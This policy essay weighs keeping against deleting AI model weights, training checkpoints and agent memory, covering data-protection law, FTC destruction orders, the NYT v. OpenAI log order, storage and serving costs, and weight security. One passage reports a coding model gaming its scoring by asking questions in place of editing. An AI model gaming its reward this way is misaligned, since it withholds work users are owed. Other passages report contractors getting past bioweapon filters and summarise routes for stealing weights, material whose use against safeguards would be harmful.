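Two years of a bank's AI assistant's memory would contain a great deal about the bank's customers, including their debts, divorces and illnesses. People who favour deletion point out that as long as the bank keeps this memory, a thief can steal it, a court can order the bank to hand it over, and the bank can use it in ways the customers never agreed to. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger says that you don't keep data for longer than you need it. Regulators have begun to apply this principle to AI models as well as customer records, and some people would extend it to models that are too dangerous to store.

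### Personal data in weights and agent memory

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this principle law. Under Article 5, an organisation may keep data that identify people only as long as it needs the data for the purpose it is processing them for. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. Chat logs and agent memories often contain personal data, so these rules clearly apply to them. Weights are a harder case because nobody can open the file and find an entry about a particular person.

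In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from the model, or of obtaining them by questioning it, deliberately or not, is insignificant. The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model tuned to imitate one person's voice is never anonymous. For most others, the national authority decides case by case, and the company has to supply evidence. France's authority has since published guidance to help providers assess their models, as iubenda's *DPO Newsletter* reports.

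Archived checkpoints may fail this test even when the released model passes. A company can put filters in front of a public model to stop it reciting someone's address, but a stored file of weights has no filters. Intermediate checkpoints may also contain details that the finished model has lost, as Choi and colleagues' results suggest. Extraction methods keep improving, so a checkpoint that passes in 2027 might fail in 2035. But the context in which a company releases or uses a model also counts, so a closely guarded archive is more likely to pass than published weights.

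Suppose a woman discovers that a developer's web crawler copied her medical history from a hacked clinic's files, and she asks the developer to erase it. The developer can delete the file from its dataset, but it cannot cut her history out of a checkpoint, because the relevant weights also serve many other purposes. It could train the model further to suppress the information, but the altered checkpoint would no longer match its recorded hash. The only sure way to erase her history is to delete every checkpoint saved after the model first trained on the file.

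Erasing the file from the dataset would also damage the training record. If the developer keeps the file's hash, inspectors can still check the random seed in Choi and colleagues' scheme, but they can no longer exactly repeat the training segment that used the file.

An authority would probably not order the destruction of a whole archive over one request. The EDPB lists measures against unlawful training, including a fine, a temporary restriction and the erasure of part of the dataset. If these are not enough, an authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. It has to consider the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, the risks to the people concerned and the cost, and it may accept retraining instead. An archive is more likely to be erased when a company has broken the rules systematically, which is also when investigators would most want to examine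 the archive.

Agent memory is easier to edit than weights, but its copies are harder to track. Suppose a supplier's former clerk asks the purchasing company to erase her phone number and its agent's notes about her mistakes. Someone can delete the entry from the live memory in a minute. But if the company keeps daily snapshots for six months, about 180 copies may remain, and restoring any of them would bring the entry back. The company could edit every snapshot, or keep a list of erased entries and delete them again after each restore. Either way, it needs a record of where the agent copied each entry, as it does when it repairs a false memory.

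A company can also be liable for copies its contractors hold. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2025 that a company may owe damages if a contractor keeps personal data after their relationship ends and then suffers a cyberattack (Bavarian State Commissioner for Data Protection, 2026). A deployer that switches memory services would therefore want the old service to delete everything promptly.

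A new EU law could require companies to keep material despite an erasure request, because Article 17 makes an exception for data that EU or national law obliges an organisation to process. But the new law would have to be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of practically everyone's communications for six months to two years. The judges objected, among other things, that the directive covered people with no known link to serious crime. A duty to keep every user's agent memory would face the same objection. A duty to keep weights would be easier to defend, since weights usually reveal much less about any one person.

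### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the company to delete any algorithms that came even partly from those data.

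Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled with the FTC in January 2021. It had used customers' photos to develop face recognition, and had kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement gave it 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected data. In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over collecting data without proper parental consent through a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. They paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete the data and any models built from it.

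Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of the data that went into it, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained by breaking the law.

The FTC may order deletion less often in future. In 2026 Law360 reported that one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, had said that people view the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", although all options remained available. Regulators also change their minds. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* describes how, in December 2025, the FTC set aside an order that had restricted what a company called Rytr could sell. Rytr could then resume the restricted business, but lifting a deletion order would not restore a model that a company had already destroyed.

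A general retention duty would conflict with such orders. If the law had required Everalbum to keep its released models for ten years, the company could not have obeyed both the law and the settlement. The words "in whole or in part" would also cover many of the files that supporters of retention want to keep, including intermediate checkpoints and later models built on the original. If an escrow agent held a copy, the regulator would have to make sure the order applied to the agent too.

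### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court instead forbade the company to delete data. The Times sued in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and looked for evidence in its output logs, which record users' conversations. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it.

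In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would preserve those chats without an order. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until the court decided otherwise, including chats that users had asked it to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete.

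The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most programmers who used OpenAI's models directly. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions and customers with zero-data-retention agreements, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the company put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open.

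OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users and rested on speculation that the newspapers might find something useful. Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reported that the company called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation in a brief. Wang declined to reconsider, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

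The two sides later agreed to end most of the duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) let OpenAI resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains, most of them apparently news sites.

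The European exemption spared OpenAI a serious legal difficulty under the GDPR. The regulation's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify. A separate exception covers legal claims, but OpenAI would have had to show that the claims required keeping the European chats.

After the dispute over keeping the logs, the newspapers asked OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that disclosing so many was disproportionate to the case. In January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's order to produce them, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

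In July the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for destroying evidence. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted billions of chats, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and kept deleting after the order of May 2025. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats because it had deleted the originals while the order was in force. They want the judge to tell the jury that the full logs would have shown ChatGPT systematically reproducing their articles. OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

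Supporters of deletion can point out that the order covered a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The company also noted that users entrust it with memories, passwords and agents that act for them. A similar order covering agent state could therefore expose even more than one covering chats.

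But the case also shows that, without a retention duty, logs can be deleted before a court orders a company to keep them. The order came more than 16 months after the Times sued, and it could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted. US law already requires companies to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but the two sides disagreed about what that meant in this case. A clear minimum retention period for logs would have avoided part of the dispute.

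TechRepublic reported that organisations were rushing to sign zero-data-retention agreements so that no court could preserve their chats. A retention law could likewise encourage companies to store less if it covered only what they choose to store. To prevent this, legislators would have to require companies to create records, as the AI Act does with logs for high-risk systems.

### Models too dangerous to keep

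The safety argument for deletion rests on what a model can do. A stolen model can cause new harm for as long as someone runs it, whereas a stolen chat log reveals past conversations. The clearest case is Häggström's example of a model that turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. If such a model has no use that could justify the risk, keeping any copy of it creates danger without benefit.

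Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would delete a model's weights if it could not protect them well enough by other means, though it expected to do so only rarely. If a released model proved too dangerous to protect, this rule would conflict with Anthropic's later promise to preserve released models. When Anthropic restated that promise in January 2026, in the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, it made an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete.

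METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and identifies nine elements that many of them share, but deletion is not one of the nine. Eleven of the policies contain measures to secure weights, and eight set conditions for halting development, though a halt alone leaves the dangerous weights in storage.

Deleting a model also offers limited protection, because the company still has the data, code and staff to train a similar one. To delete the model completely, the company must find every copy, including backups, checkpoints from the last days of training and versions tuned for particular customers. Deletion therefore protects mainly against theft and careless reuse of a model that has stayed inside the company. It can also be a mistake, because researchers might later find that the alarming test result was wrong, or might need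 the model to develop a defence against others like it.

### How far the two sides can compromise

Suppose a shop's face-recognition system wrongly identifies a customer as a thief, and he sues. Meanwhile, a regulator finds that the developer trained the system on illegally collected photos and orders the model destroyed within 90 days. The customer's expert wants to test how often the system misidentifies people who look like him, but can't do so once the model is destroyed.

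An exemption for legal claims would solve his problem. Article 18 of the GDPR similarly lets people who need their own data for a claim ask an organisation to keep the data but stop using them. The destruction order could let the court's expert hold one copy, ban every other use and require its destruction when the case ends. This works only for claims that people have already made or can reasonably expect, because otherwise a company could keep everything on the grounds that somebody might sue one day.

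Some supporters of retention would go further and put all withdrawn models in sealed archives. Whether this is acceptable depends on the reason for deletion. If the regulator wants to deprive the company of what it gained, sealing the model so that the company can't use it works almost as well as destroying it. If the aim is to protect people whose medical histories are in the weights, or to prevent the theft of a model that can design weapons, sealing reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. ChatGPT users who had deleted their chats also had a reasonable complaint about OpenAI's locked store, even if no outsider ever read the chats, because the company had kept what they asked it to delete.

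Shorter retention periods are the easiest compromise to reconcile with data protection law, since legislators can match each period to a purpose. Inspectors might need training checkpoints for a few months, and operators might need a fallback model for a year. Shorter limits would settle many routine conflicts over storage, but they would not help when someone discovers the harm late. In the earlier example, a former employee reports bad safety tests in 2030, but the company deleted the model in 2028.

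When a model must be deleted, the regulator could examine it first. The company would record the model's hash, run an agreed set of tests and keep the full transcripts, and people with pending claims could submit their own questions. A retention law could let destruction orders override its requirements once this examination was over, or immediately if the danger was urgent. Staff would have to remove personal data and dangerous material such as weapon instructions from the transcripts.

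The hash would help identify a leftover copy that turned up later, but only if the copy were exact. Hashes are less suitable for short pieces of personal data. Anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match, so a company that replaces a deleted number with its hash may not have erased it.

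## What retention would cost

For a large developer, storing a model costs very little compared with training it. Keeping chips ready to run an old model costs much more than storage, and the staff who maintain the archive may well cost more than the disks.

### Storing a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion weights, the size of Moonshot's open model Kimi K2. At 2 bytes per weight, one checkpoint takes 2 terabytes (TB). A full training state, at about 14 bytes per weight, takes 14 TB. Keeping 1,000 training states from the run would take 14,000 TB, or 14 petabytes (PB).

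The price of storage depends on how soon someone needs the data. AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists archive storage at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, or about $1 per TB, but retrieving a file takes 12 to 48 hours. Amazon's standard storage, which returns files immediately, costs $21 to $23 per TB per month, according to Cloudian, a storage company. This table rounds these prices to $1 and $20 per TB per month.

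| What the developer keeps | Size | Archive, per month | Fast storage, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one released model | 2 TB | $2 | $40 |
| One training state | 14 TB | $14 | $280 |
| Weights from 1,000 points in training | 2 PB | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| 1,000 training states | 14 PB | $14,000 | $280,000 |

Amazon also charges up to $20 per TB to retrieve archived files. Retrieving ten training states for an inspector would add up to $2,800, and retrieving all 1,000 would add up to $280,000. Amazon bills each archived file for at least 180 days, so if a rule let developers delete checkpoints after three months, they would still pay for about six months of storage.

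Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training Grok 4, the largest training run it lists, cost $490 million. The estimate is based on 246 million hours of chip time at about $2 an hour. Storing the 14 PB for a year would cost $168,000 in archive storage, or 0.03% of the training cost, and $3.4 million in fast storage, or 0.7%. If Grok 4 has three trillion weights rather than one trillion, the shares would be about 0.1% and 2%.

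Storage is getting more expensive, though. Kannisto (2026) writes in *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing* that the storage provider raised its monthly price from €7 to €7.95 per TB in August because large hard drives had more than tripled in price within a year. Buyers of such drives were waiting more than 52 weeks for delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Expect HDD, SSD shortages as AI rewrites the rules of storage hierarchy*. Even if archive prices rose tenfold, storing the 14 PB would cost $1.7 million a year, which a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run could easily afford.

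The hard drive shortage matters more to a university or charity that wants to store its own archive. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder* reports that the Internet Archive, Wikimedia and academics are struggling to find drives or paying extremely high prices. A 14 PB archive would fill about 640 drives of 22 TB each, not counting backups.

### How the estimate compares with real runs

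Published checkpoint sizes support the figure of 14 bytes per weight. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, gives 105 GB for a model with 8 billion weights, 912 GB for 70 billion and 5.29 TB for 405 billion, all about 13 bytes per weight. For its largest model, labelled "1T", it first gave 15 TB. A later table from OpenSFS (2026) gives 18 TB, but StorageReview reports that this model has 1.25 trillion weights, which works out to about 14 bytes per weight. Lockwood's *storage for LLM training* uses 16 bytes as a rule of thumb. Storing 1,000 training states would therefore probably take between 13 and 16 PB.

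The number of checkpoints is less certain. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs, an average of about 2,100 per run, for VAST, which sells storage to AI developers. In one run, a model with 800 billion weights was saved to shared storage every 40 minutes. At 14 bytes per weight, that is about 400 TB a day, or 36 PB over 90 days, which would cost $36,000 a month to archive.

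Smaller runs produce much less data. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes Solar Open, a language model trained on 504 chips. During the main phase of training, the software typically saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours. The project's storage grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. Archiving that much data costs about $510 a month.

At the other extreme, MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips should save its state 967 times a day. Something in such a cluster fails about every half hour, and MLCommons assumes about 20 saves between failures so that each failure loses little work. At 15 TB per save, the copies would total over 14 PB a day. Keeping every copy from 90 days of training would cost about $1.3 million a month, even in archival storage. But Lockwood's data suggest that developers write the most frequent copies to drives inside the training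 servers and send only some of them to shared storage. A retention duty could be limited to the copies that reach shared storage, which would let developers keep overwriting the others within minutes.

The duty would also cost more if it covered experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If the volume of checkpoints rose in proportion to spending, a scheme that covered every run, like Shavit's, would need roughly four to ten times as much storage as one that covered only the final runs of released models. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the spending,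 such as that on generating synthetic data, produces no checkpoints.

### Keeping a model ready to run

Storing one released model's weights in an archive costs about $24 a year at these prices, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of its promise to preserve weights as a "small and low-cost first step". Serving a model costs more because it has to sit in the memory of working chips to answer requests, and those chips cost the same whether or not anyone uses the model. The cost and complexity of serving rise roughly in line with the number of models, which is why Anthropic retires old ones.

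vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*, which covers a widely used program for running models, gives 16 chips as the smallest set-up for Kimi K2 on Nvidia's H800. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, one idle copy costs

$$16 \times \$3 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \approx \$420{,}000\ \text{a year}$$

Three dollars is a fairly low price at the end of 2026. IntuitionLabs found in October that two providers charged $3.99 for an H100, a similar chip, and that Amazon charged $6.88 without a commitment. At those prices, the idle copy would cost $559,000 or $964,000 a year. A company willing to use a wider range of older chips might pay less. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price in November at $1.60 for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100.

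The number of chips also varies. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion weights but takes up only 1.56 TB, because Moonshot released most of them at about 4 bits each. AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its recent MI355X chips, while NVIDIA's recipe for the older H200 uses 32. At $3 an hour each, 32 chips would cost $841,000 a year.

A legislator could choose between three levels of readiness for a model the size of Kimi K2:

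| Level | What the company pays for | Time to restart | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold storage | 2 TB in an archive | Uncertain, perhaps weeks | $24 |
| Restart within days | 2 TB of fast storage, four two-day trials on 16 chips, and four weeks of an engineer's time at an assumed $10,000 a week | Days | About $50,000 |
| Standby | 16 chips all year, plus the same storage and engineer | Minutes | About $460,000 |

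Sixteen chips are enough for inspectors or a small group of critical customers, but not for millions of users. For a full rollback, a company could load the old version onto the chips that had been running the new one, so it wouldn't need a second, idle fleet. The middle level would then be enough for most fallbacks. Relying on renting chips in an emergency would be riskier. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush for chips in spring 2026 that drove H100 rental prices up by 40%.

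Even keeping models on standby is cheap for the largest developers. If each of the 16 models that Anthropic serves needed 16 idle chips, the chips would cost $6.7 million a year in total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The expense that leads Anthropic to retire models must therefore come mostly from serving customers, who need many copies of each model, and from the engineering needed to keep every model compatible with changing systems.

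### When a model changes every few hours

These sums assume it is clear what counts as a version. At the fastest pace Jackson and colleagues describe, one update every five hours, Cursor would produce 1,752 versions of Composer a year.

Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If Cursor updated the model 1,752 times a year and stored every version at 2 bytes per weight, the archive would grow by about 3.5 PB a year. Storing the archive would cost $3,500 a month after the first year, while keeping all 1,752 versions on standby would cost about $737 million a year. A law could therefore reasonably require a company to store every version but keep only one or two on standby.

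Models that a company uses internally are harder to count. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these models have no customers who need a stable version, so the company can retrain them continually on its own data. One model can also split into several variants that develop separately. If 20 teams each retrained their own variant daily, the company would have 7,300 versions after a year, or 14.6 PB at 2 TB each.

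A law could require companies to keep a copy of a model after each significant change, but someone would have to decide which changes are significant. Kwon and Casper find that the EU's Code of Practice and the state laws in California and New York largely leave this to the company. In their example, a company assesses a model in January and retrains it daily in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company can treat each day's change as too small to report. A retention duty with the same trigger would let the company keep only January's copy.

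Fixed intervals are harder to evade. The law could require a weekly copy of the weights of each variant in regular use, and another copy whenever the company gives the model new tools or much more computing power. Changes that don't alter the weights, such as a new system prompt, need only a change log entry with the full text, which takes up almost no space.

### Keeping fewer copies, or only the differences

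Intervals also reduce the amount of storage. For a year of Composer versions at the fastest pace, the totals would be:

| Copies kept | Number | Size | Archive, per month | Fast storage, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every version | 1,752 | 3,504 TB | $3,504 | $70,080 |
| One a day | 365 | 730 TB | $730 | $14,600 |
| One a week | 52 | 104 TB | $104 | $2,080 |
| One a month | 12 | 24 TB | $24 | $480 |

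A company could also delete some versions as they age. It might keep every version for 30 days, one a day for the rest of the year and one a month for the next nine years. After ten years it would have 587 copies and pay about $1,200 a month to store them, compared with 17,520 copies and $35,000 a month if it had kept every version.

Thinning can destroy evidence of faults that came and went quickly. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring system did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the scoring. If Cursor had kept only one version a month, it might not have saved the worst one. A rule could address this by requiring the company to keep whichever version was in use when its monitoring raised an alarm.

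A developer could also shrink a training archive by keeping the weights from all 1,000 checkpoints but the optimizer's values from only every tenth, since auditors may want to test many checkpoints but re-run only a few intervals of training. This would take 3.2 PB instead of 14 PB.

Another way to save space is to store one full model and only the differences between it and each later version. *D-QRELO* (2026) gives the total for one base model and *K* variants as

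$$(1+\rho K)\times M$$

where *M* is the size of a full model and *ρ* is the size of a compressed difference as a share of a full model. If *ρ* were 0.1, a base model of 2 TB and 364 daily successors would take 75 TB instead of 730. But this method restores each variant only approximately. The restored file would not match the hash of the original, and a company could argue that the approximation, not the model, had caused a fault that an investigator found.

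Compression of checkpoints kept as evidence should therefore be lossless, meaning it restores the original exactly. *ULPack* (2026) introduces a lossless method that exploits how small most changes between successive checkpoints are. On average, it produced files up to 15% smaller than existing methods did in the main phase of training, and 29.8% smaller than the best of them did in reinforcement learning. Compression improved as training went on and the changes became smaller. The experiments covered models with up to 12 billion weights, so the savings for a model a hundred times larger are uncertain.

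Two other methods save more space, but they are designed for recovery after a crash. *BitSnap* (2025) makes the weights 16 times smaller and the optimizer's values half as large. This would reduce a training state of 14 TB to about 6 TB, since the optimizer accounts for 12 of the 14. It partly relies on rounding numbers, so training might not resume exactly as before. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves a layer of the model only when it has changed enough since the last save, and needs on average about 17 times less storage than an earlier method. The restored model may then combine layers from different moments, so it may not match the model as it was at any point in training, though it is good enough for restarting training.

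If a full copy is damaged, every version saved as differences from it is also lost, so a company would need to save a new full copy now and then and keep a backup of each full copy.

### Storing agents' memory

The text that agents read and write is cheap to store. If a service has ten million users and each user's agent processes 100,000 new tokens a day, the total is a trillion tokens a day, which Lockwood estimates at a few terabytes. At 4 TB a day, six months of records would fill 720 TB, which costs $720 a month in archival storage or $14,400 a month in fast storage.

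Files and running programs take up far more space than logs. If each user had one project and the agent kept 500 MB of old files for it, the default limit in Hermes, the total would be 5 PB and cost $5,000 a month in archive storage. If the service saved a full 10 GB copy of each user's sandbox every day for six months, the copies would take up 18,000 PB and cost $18 million a month. A law that required full daily copies could cost thousands of times as much as one that required complete logs. Saving only what had changed, as DeltaBox does, would remove most of the difference.

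Companies should not have to keep the server's temporary record of what the model has processed. AMD estimates that the record takes up about 14.5 GB for a million-token session with Kimi K3. The session's text takes up about 4 MB, and the company can rebuild the record by running that text through the model again.

### Staff, lawyers and small firms

Storage prices don't include the people who run the archive. Engineers have to check that files are intact and that old software still runs. Lawyers have to decide which records a court order covers, and whether the company must delete the former clerk's phone number from 180 snapshots. If this work took five people at an assumed $300,000 a year each, it would cost $1.5 million a year, or nine times as much as archiving the 14 PB.

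Security may add to the cost of retention. Kwon and Casper warn that protecting highly capable internal models requires significant upfront investment and slows their deployment, and that competition discourages companies from paying for it. A company that would otherwise have deleted an old model would have to protect it for as long as it remained dangerous.

Old hardware gets cheaper to keep at first. In Sarı's index, the median rental price for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, so a company that sets some aside for old models gives up less income each year. But spare parts and engineers who know the machines will become harder to find.

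Many of these costs would be no lower for a small company. The archive team would cost about 0.03% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but 1.1% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent over a year. A start-up that trains a model with 8 billion weights could archive 1,000 training states for about $105 a month, but hiring even one person to manage them might be a serious burden. Legislators could exempt companies below a certain level of computing power or number of users, or let small firms share an archive and its staff.

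Firms that adapt an open model could save space by storing only their changes, but someone would have to keep the original. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot stopped offering that model and nobody else had kept it, a record of Cursor's changes would not be enough to restore Composer 2.5.

The simplest arrangement is for developers to pay for their own archives, since they decide how large their models are and how often to update them. They could pass the cost on to customers. When a regulator wants more than the standard requirement, such as keeping a model on standby for two years, it could pay part of the cost, which would discourage it from asking for everything. Public research funds could pay for access by historians and scientists, who benefit from old models even though companies didn't build the models for them.

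Developers could also pay in advance. At current prices, ten years of archive storage would cost $240 for one released model's weights and about $1.7 million for the 14 PB of training states. A regulator could collect the payment when the model is released, so the money would still be available if the developer went bankrupt.

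## Who would hold the copies, and how they could be protected

Storing a retired model's weights costs a few dollars a year, but the holder must also protect them from theft. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer could not take the copy back. A retention requirement therefore has to specify who holds the copies and how well the holder must protect them.

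### The routes to a model's weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including attacking outdated software, stealing passwords, bribing or blackmailing staff, compromising a supplier and breaking into the building. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government.

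One of the 38 attacks is to find an extra copy that the company protects less well than the main one. Another is to go through a vendor that has access to sensitive information, which would include an escrow agent with a readable copy. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

RAND also defined five security levels (SL), according to the attackers each should usually stop:

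| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its rules for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep weights only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Give no third party access to the weights |
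| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Have no way to recover a lost key |

From SL2 upwards, RAND advises companies to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. A company required to keep one archived copy could still follow this advice, especially if it deleted its working copies when it retired the model. Following the advice would be harder if the company had to give copies to outsiders.

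At the highest security levels, RAND's rules conflict with escrow. SL4 bars third parties from the weights. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network, so a 2 TB model would take 40 months to reach an escrow agent. RAND makes an exception for weights sealed inside a device that can run the model but can't release it, though it knew of no such device in 2024. SL5 also rules out spare keys, since a thief could use one, but an archive that lost its only key would lose the evidence. RAND was considering only theft, and left it to others to work out how to keep models available.

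An archived model is easier to protect than one in service, which has to be online to answer customers. A company can store the archived copy on disks in a vault with no network connection, so a thief would need physical access or inside help. This would suit old models kept for research or investigations, but not a fallback that has to be running within hours.

### How well developers protect weights in 2026

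A commentary from mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop nation-states. This is one commentator's estimate, not an audit result, but it fits what the companies say. Anthropic designed its "ASL-3" security measures to protect weights against non-state attackers. The measures include limits on how fast data can leave its network and two-person authorisation for certain actions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy extends the protection to threats from insiders and recommends SL4 for the whole industry.

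The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. But an escrow agent, also an outside firm, would hold the weights or a key to them. RAND's SL3 requires any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

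RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* now describes a purpose-built facility meant to reach it, with limited connectivity and fixed software. These restrictions would seriously handicap a commercial service but would matter much less for an archive that inspectors open a few times a year.

### When an old model is still worth stealing

A retired model can be more dangerous if stolen than it ever was in public use. Anthropic's Fable 5, which is on general release, has broader filters than the restricted Mythos 5, but the two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

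The weights lose most of their value to criminals once anyone can download a model at least as good. The same commentary suggests this has already happened to Mythos 5, because its author considers the freely available GLM 5.3 equally capable. Even if that is right overall, the comparison has to cover each dangerous skill separately, because an open model might write better software than a retired one but know less about viruses.

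Older models can remain useful to attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes suspected state-backed groups and criminals using Claude in hacking operations. According to WDBO, only one of the report's misuse cases, a campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved the newer Fable or Mythos models. The attackers used Anthropic's service, not stolen weights, and the company could report only the cases it found.

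WDBO also reported that Anthropic considered its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, well below the threshold for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user. A less skilled user might still benefit. In August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all thought their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

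Rival companies might also steal an archive to study the weights for clues about how the developer built the model or, if the archive includes the full training state, to continue the training themselves. The holder should therefore review the protection of each file, perhaps once a year, and relax it only when thieves could get everything useful in the file elsewhere.

### Protection until publication or deletion

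Commitment 6 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already requires a company that signs the Code to protect a model with systemic risk until it has published the weights or securely deleted them. The company must specify which attackers it is guarding against, including insiders and non-state outside groups. For unreleased weights, the standard measures include strong encryption, with the keys kept in a dedicated security chip. The commitment does not apply to a model if a more capable one has publicly available weights.

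A retention duty would prolong this burden. The company in the earlier example released a model in January 2027 and replaced it in June 2028. If it securely deleted the weights then, its obligations under Commitment 6 would end. If the law required it to keep the weights for ten years from release, it might have to protect them until January 2037. But if a more capable open model appeared in June 2029, the exemption would apply and the extra burden would last only one year.

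The exemption would also leave a gap, because from June 2029 the company would still have to keep the weights but Commitment 6 would no longer require it to protect them. The file could still contain personal data, and an investigator would need it to be intact. A retention law should therefore set its own minimum protections, such as encryption and regular checks that the file is unchanged. It should also define "more capable", so that a company couldn't stop protecting a model with exceptional skill in biology just because an open model was better at mathematics.

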